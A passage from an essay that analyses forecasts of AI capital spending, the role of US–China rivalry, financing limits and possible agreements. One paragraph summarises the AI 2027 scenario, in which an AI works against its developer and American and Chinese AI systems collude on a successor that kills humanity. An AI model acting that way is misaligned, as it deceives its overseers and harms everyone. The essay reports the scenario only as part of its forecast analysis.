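China plays little part in the reasoning behind the table. Aschenbrenner wrote that companies would invest if they expected a sufficient return, and mentioned that national security could motivate a government project "if nothing else". China matters far more in a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which argues that China could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". He thought Chinese factories could make adequate chips, and China adds power plants much faster than the United States. He urged Americans to plan for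 an all-out Chinese effort and to relax environmental rules so that they could build the data centres at home.

China has not outbuilt the United States so far. It has the electricity to do so, but according to UDN's report on the SemiAnalysis data, the shortage of chips is the biggest constraint on its expansion. Aschenbrenner wrote that China's effort would begin once the Communist Party grasped the importance of AGI, so he could reply that it has not yet begun, but he would have to repeat that reply every year until it does.

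His view of China also affects the table because it leads him to rule out a safety treaty, the main political event that could hold spending below his figures for 2028 and 2030. He calls a treaty "fanciful" because two governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate would also fear being left behind for good. Readers who think a treaty is possible can read those rows as a forecast of spending without one.

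Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in the outcome. Fortune (2026) reports that he runs a hedge fund based on the essay's predictions, with more than $1.5 billion under management. Readers can check his figures for 2026 regardless of his motives, but his warnings about China support policies that would favour the companies such a fund might own.

### Two settlements in *AI 2027*

China has a larger part in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In mid-2026 it has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, consistent with the earlier estimates of its real share. The Chinese government decides that the country is losing the AI race and brings its companies into one national effort. New chips, including some smuggled from Taiwan, go to a Centralized Development Zone. The zone comes to hold about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, roughly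 as much as one leading American company. China also steals an American model.

The Chinese government has not pooled its companies' chips in this way. The scenario's estimate of China's resources has so far proved more accurate than its prediction of how the government would use them.

In one version of the rest of the story, the leading American company learns that its newest AI may be working against it but carries on because China is only a couple of months behind. Both countries open special zones where AI systems design factories and robots build more robots, partly because each country fears the other will gain a military advantage. The American and Chinese AI systems then negotiate a peace treaty and design a common successor to enforce it. The successor serves the AI systems' aims, and in 2030 it kills humanity with biological weapons.

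In the other version, the US government concentrates the country's computing power in one project, brings in outside experts and slows down long enough to build an AI that obeys its overseers. China's AI also becomes superintelligent, but it has less computing power and does not obey Beijing. It agrees to cooperate with the Americans in return for resources in distant space, and China's rulers are bound by that agreement.

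Neither settlement holds investment down, because each comes after the period of fastest progress and leaves the new economy growing. State rivalry also drives the robot factories in the first version, so the assumption about China affects investment there much more than it does in Aschenbrenner's table. In 2026, however, investment was still growing for commercial reasons, and the present figures don't show that a military build-up will follow.

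The same assumption can lead to a very different result. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, China also pools its resources to overtake the United States, but TSMC's factories are destroyed. Both countries rush to build the world's largest chip foundry, which takes more than four years, and neither can add much computing power until then. Governments may be desperate to spend, but there are few chips to buy. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028 that depend instead on whether American policy lets China obtain American computing power.

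### Forecasts without a rival

GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, treats the world as one economy and includes no rivalry between states. The model works in a loop.

1. Investors pay for chips and for research into better algorithms.
2. These allow AI to perform a larger share of the tasks that people do at work.
3. Automation raises output.
4. Investors decide how much of the output to put back into AI and how much to consume.

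Decision-makers in the model choose how much to invest so that consumption over time is as valuable as possible. Investment grows quickly if automating another task costs little and adds a lot to output, and slowly if the remaining tasks are hard to automate. A treaty or an arms race would have to be added as an outside assumption, for example as a tax on computing power or a subsidy for it.

The GATE model therefore suggests that AI investment could escalate in a world without China, but this result depends on assumptions about automation that nobody can yet check. The model's simulated investors also know more about the future than real investors do. Under its standard settings, the optimal level of investment is far higher than what companies invest today.

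Forecasters can also exclude an agreement by making their forecasts conditional. The AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. This is a reasonable way to study the technology, but readers can easily leave out the condition when they quote the dates. Suppose such a forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of some milestone by 2030, and there is a 25 per cent chance of an agreement that would prevent it. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60, or 45 per cent. Citing the original 60 per cent as proof that no agreement will come would be circular, because the forecast already assumed there would be none.

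### Three paths to 2028

The following illustration is arithmetic, not a forecast. It applies three growth rates to the four companies' $725 billion in 2026 for two years. The last column compares the result with the cash their businesses might bring in. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* puts that cash at $498 billion for the first nine months of 2026, 24 per cent more than a year earlier. At the same growth rate, it would be about $1.02 trillion in 2028.

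| Growth per year | Spending in 2027 | Spending in 2028 | Spending minus operating cash in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | $1.28 trillion | $2.27 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| 30% | $940 billion | $1.23 trillion | $200 billion |
| 0% | $725 billion | $725 billion | −$300 billion |

On the highest path, spending would equal about 7 per cent of American output, and lenders and shareholders would have to supply more than half of that spending. For comparison, City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* reports that JPMorgan expects AI companies worldwide to borrow $450 billion through investment-grade bonds in 2027. Investors would provide much more than that only if AI revenue kept growing very fast. The path also requires that turbine makers and chip factories expand, that Taiwan remain at peace, and that no agreement limit data centres, but it does not require China's own spending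 to rise.

If investors hesitated, fear of China might persuade the US government to step in. State rivalry could make the most difference here, but it would have to lead to spending of $1.25 trillion a year. Aschenbrenner calculates that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes, at their peak, each took a share of the economy worth about $100 billion a year today, roughly a twelfth as much.

The middle path requires less revenue growth, and the companies could borrow the rest of the money without much difficulty. Relations with China could stay about as they are, with both talks and export controls continuing. This path would also be compatible with an agreement that limited only the training of the largest models.

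State rivalry could still add noticeably to AI spending without being its main cause. If it raised annual growth from 30 to 40 per cent, spending in 2028 would be $1.42 trillion instead of $1.23 trillion, or 16 per cent more. The ten-point increase is hypothetical.

If spending stopped growing, the four companies would still add $725 billion of buildings and machines every year. Spending could level off because of disappointing revenue, a power shortage, a shareholder revolt, or an agreement between the United States and China to cap the number of chips in use. All three companies that have commented on 2027 expect to spend more than in 2026, so they would have to change their plans soon for spending to stay flat. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in total in 2027, unless there is some serious "pacing" of AI.

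### Why an agreement might not cut spending

A limit on training might restrict little of what companies pay for, because most chips will not train the largest models. Aschenbrenner expected a strong majority to run finished models for customers, and noted that in 2024 only about 45,000 of Meta's 350,000 leading chips, or 13 per cent, were in its largest training clusters. If training took a quarter of all chips and an agreement halved that share, an eighth of all chips would become available. Companies would rent those out too if customers were still waiting for capacity.

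A training limit could cost more over a longer period, because companies count on better models to bring in new customers. Without them, revenue might level off, and investment would eventually do the same. This would take time because businesses are still learning to use existing models.

A limit on use would affect investment much sooner. Google estimates that its servers last six years. To give investors a 10 per cent annual return, servers that cost $100 have to earn about $23 a year over that period. If investors feared that an agreement would force the company to switch the servers off after three years, they would want about $40 a year. Many projects that made sense at $23 would not be worth building at $40, even before governments had signed anything.

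Some agreements would even increase spending by Chinese companies, such as one in which the United States sold China more chips. Rhodium already expects shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips, which began in August, to raise Chinese investment in the second half of 2026.

### What could stop the escalation without an agreement

Finance is the nearest limit on AI investment. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell to $62 billion for the four American companies over the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter only Microsoft's was positive. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their latest quarterly reports, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. In a Bank of America survey that PYMNTS Intelligence cites, 52 per cent of fund managers expected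 at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

Chinese companies have less room to increase AI spending than American companies. Revenue from AI models covers under 8 per cent of China's AI spending in 2026, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue equals about 13 per cent of American spending on data centres. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, told The New York Times that in the long run a lack of money would probably limit China more than a lack of chips.

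Rhodium warned in September that further expansion probably depended on the stock market. Four leading Chinese AI start-ups raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about 9 billion in all of 2025, according to World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國*. City News Service later reported that shares in two of the four, Zhipu and MiniMax, had fallen to about a tenth of their peak. New shareholders may be hard to find after such a fall, although Tencent spent more in the third quarter than in all of 2025. If Beijing replaced private investors with state money, rivalry would keep the spending going after the commercial case had failed. Rhodium doesn't expect Beijing to do this for AI laboratories.

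Shortages can also stop companies from spending money they have. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system could eventually need nine gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any industrial site uses today. Companies could avoid drawing that much power at one site by spreading a training run across several. But a shortage that delays construction can also raise prices, so spending may keep rising for a while even as new computing power falls short.

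Any slowdown would probably be gradual because companies have already signed so many contracts. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to over $3 trillion of future spending, including $1.3 trillion of leases, according to DonanımHaber's *Teknoloji devleri yapay zeka için 3 trilyon dolar daha harcayacak*. Some of the payments stretch over decades, and some have nothing to do with data centres. Alphabet's commitments are about eight times what they were a year ago. If the United States and China agreed to limit data centres in 2028, these companies would still owe rent on buildings they could not fill, and so would have a strong reason to lobby against the agreement before anyone signed it.
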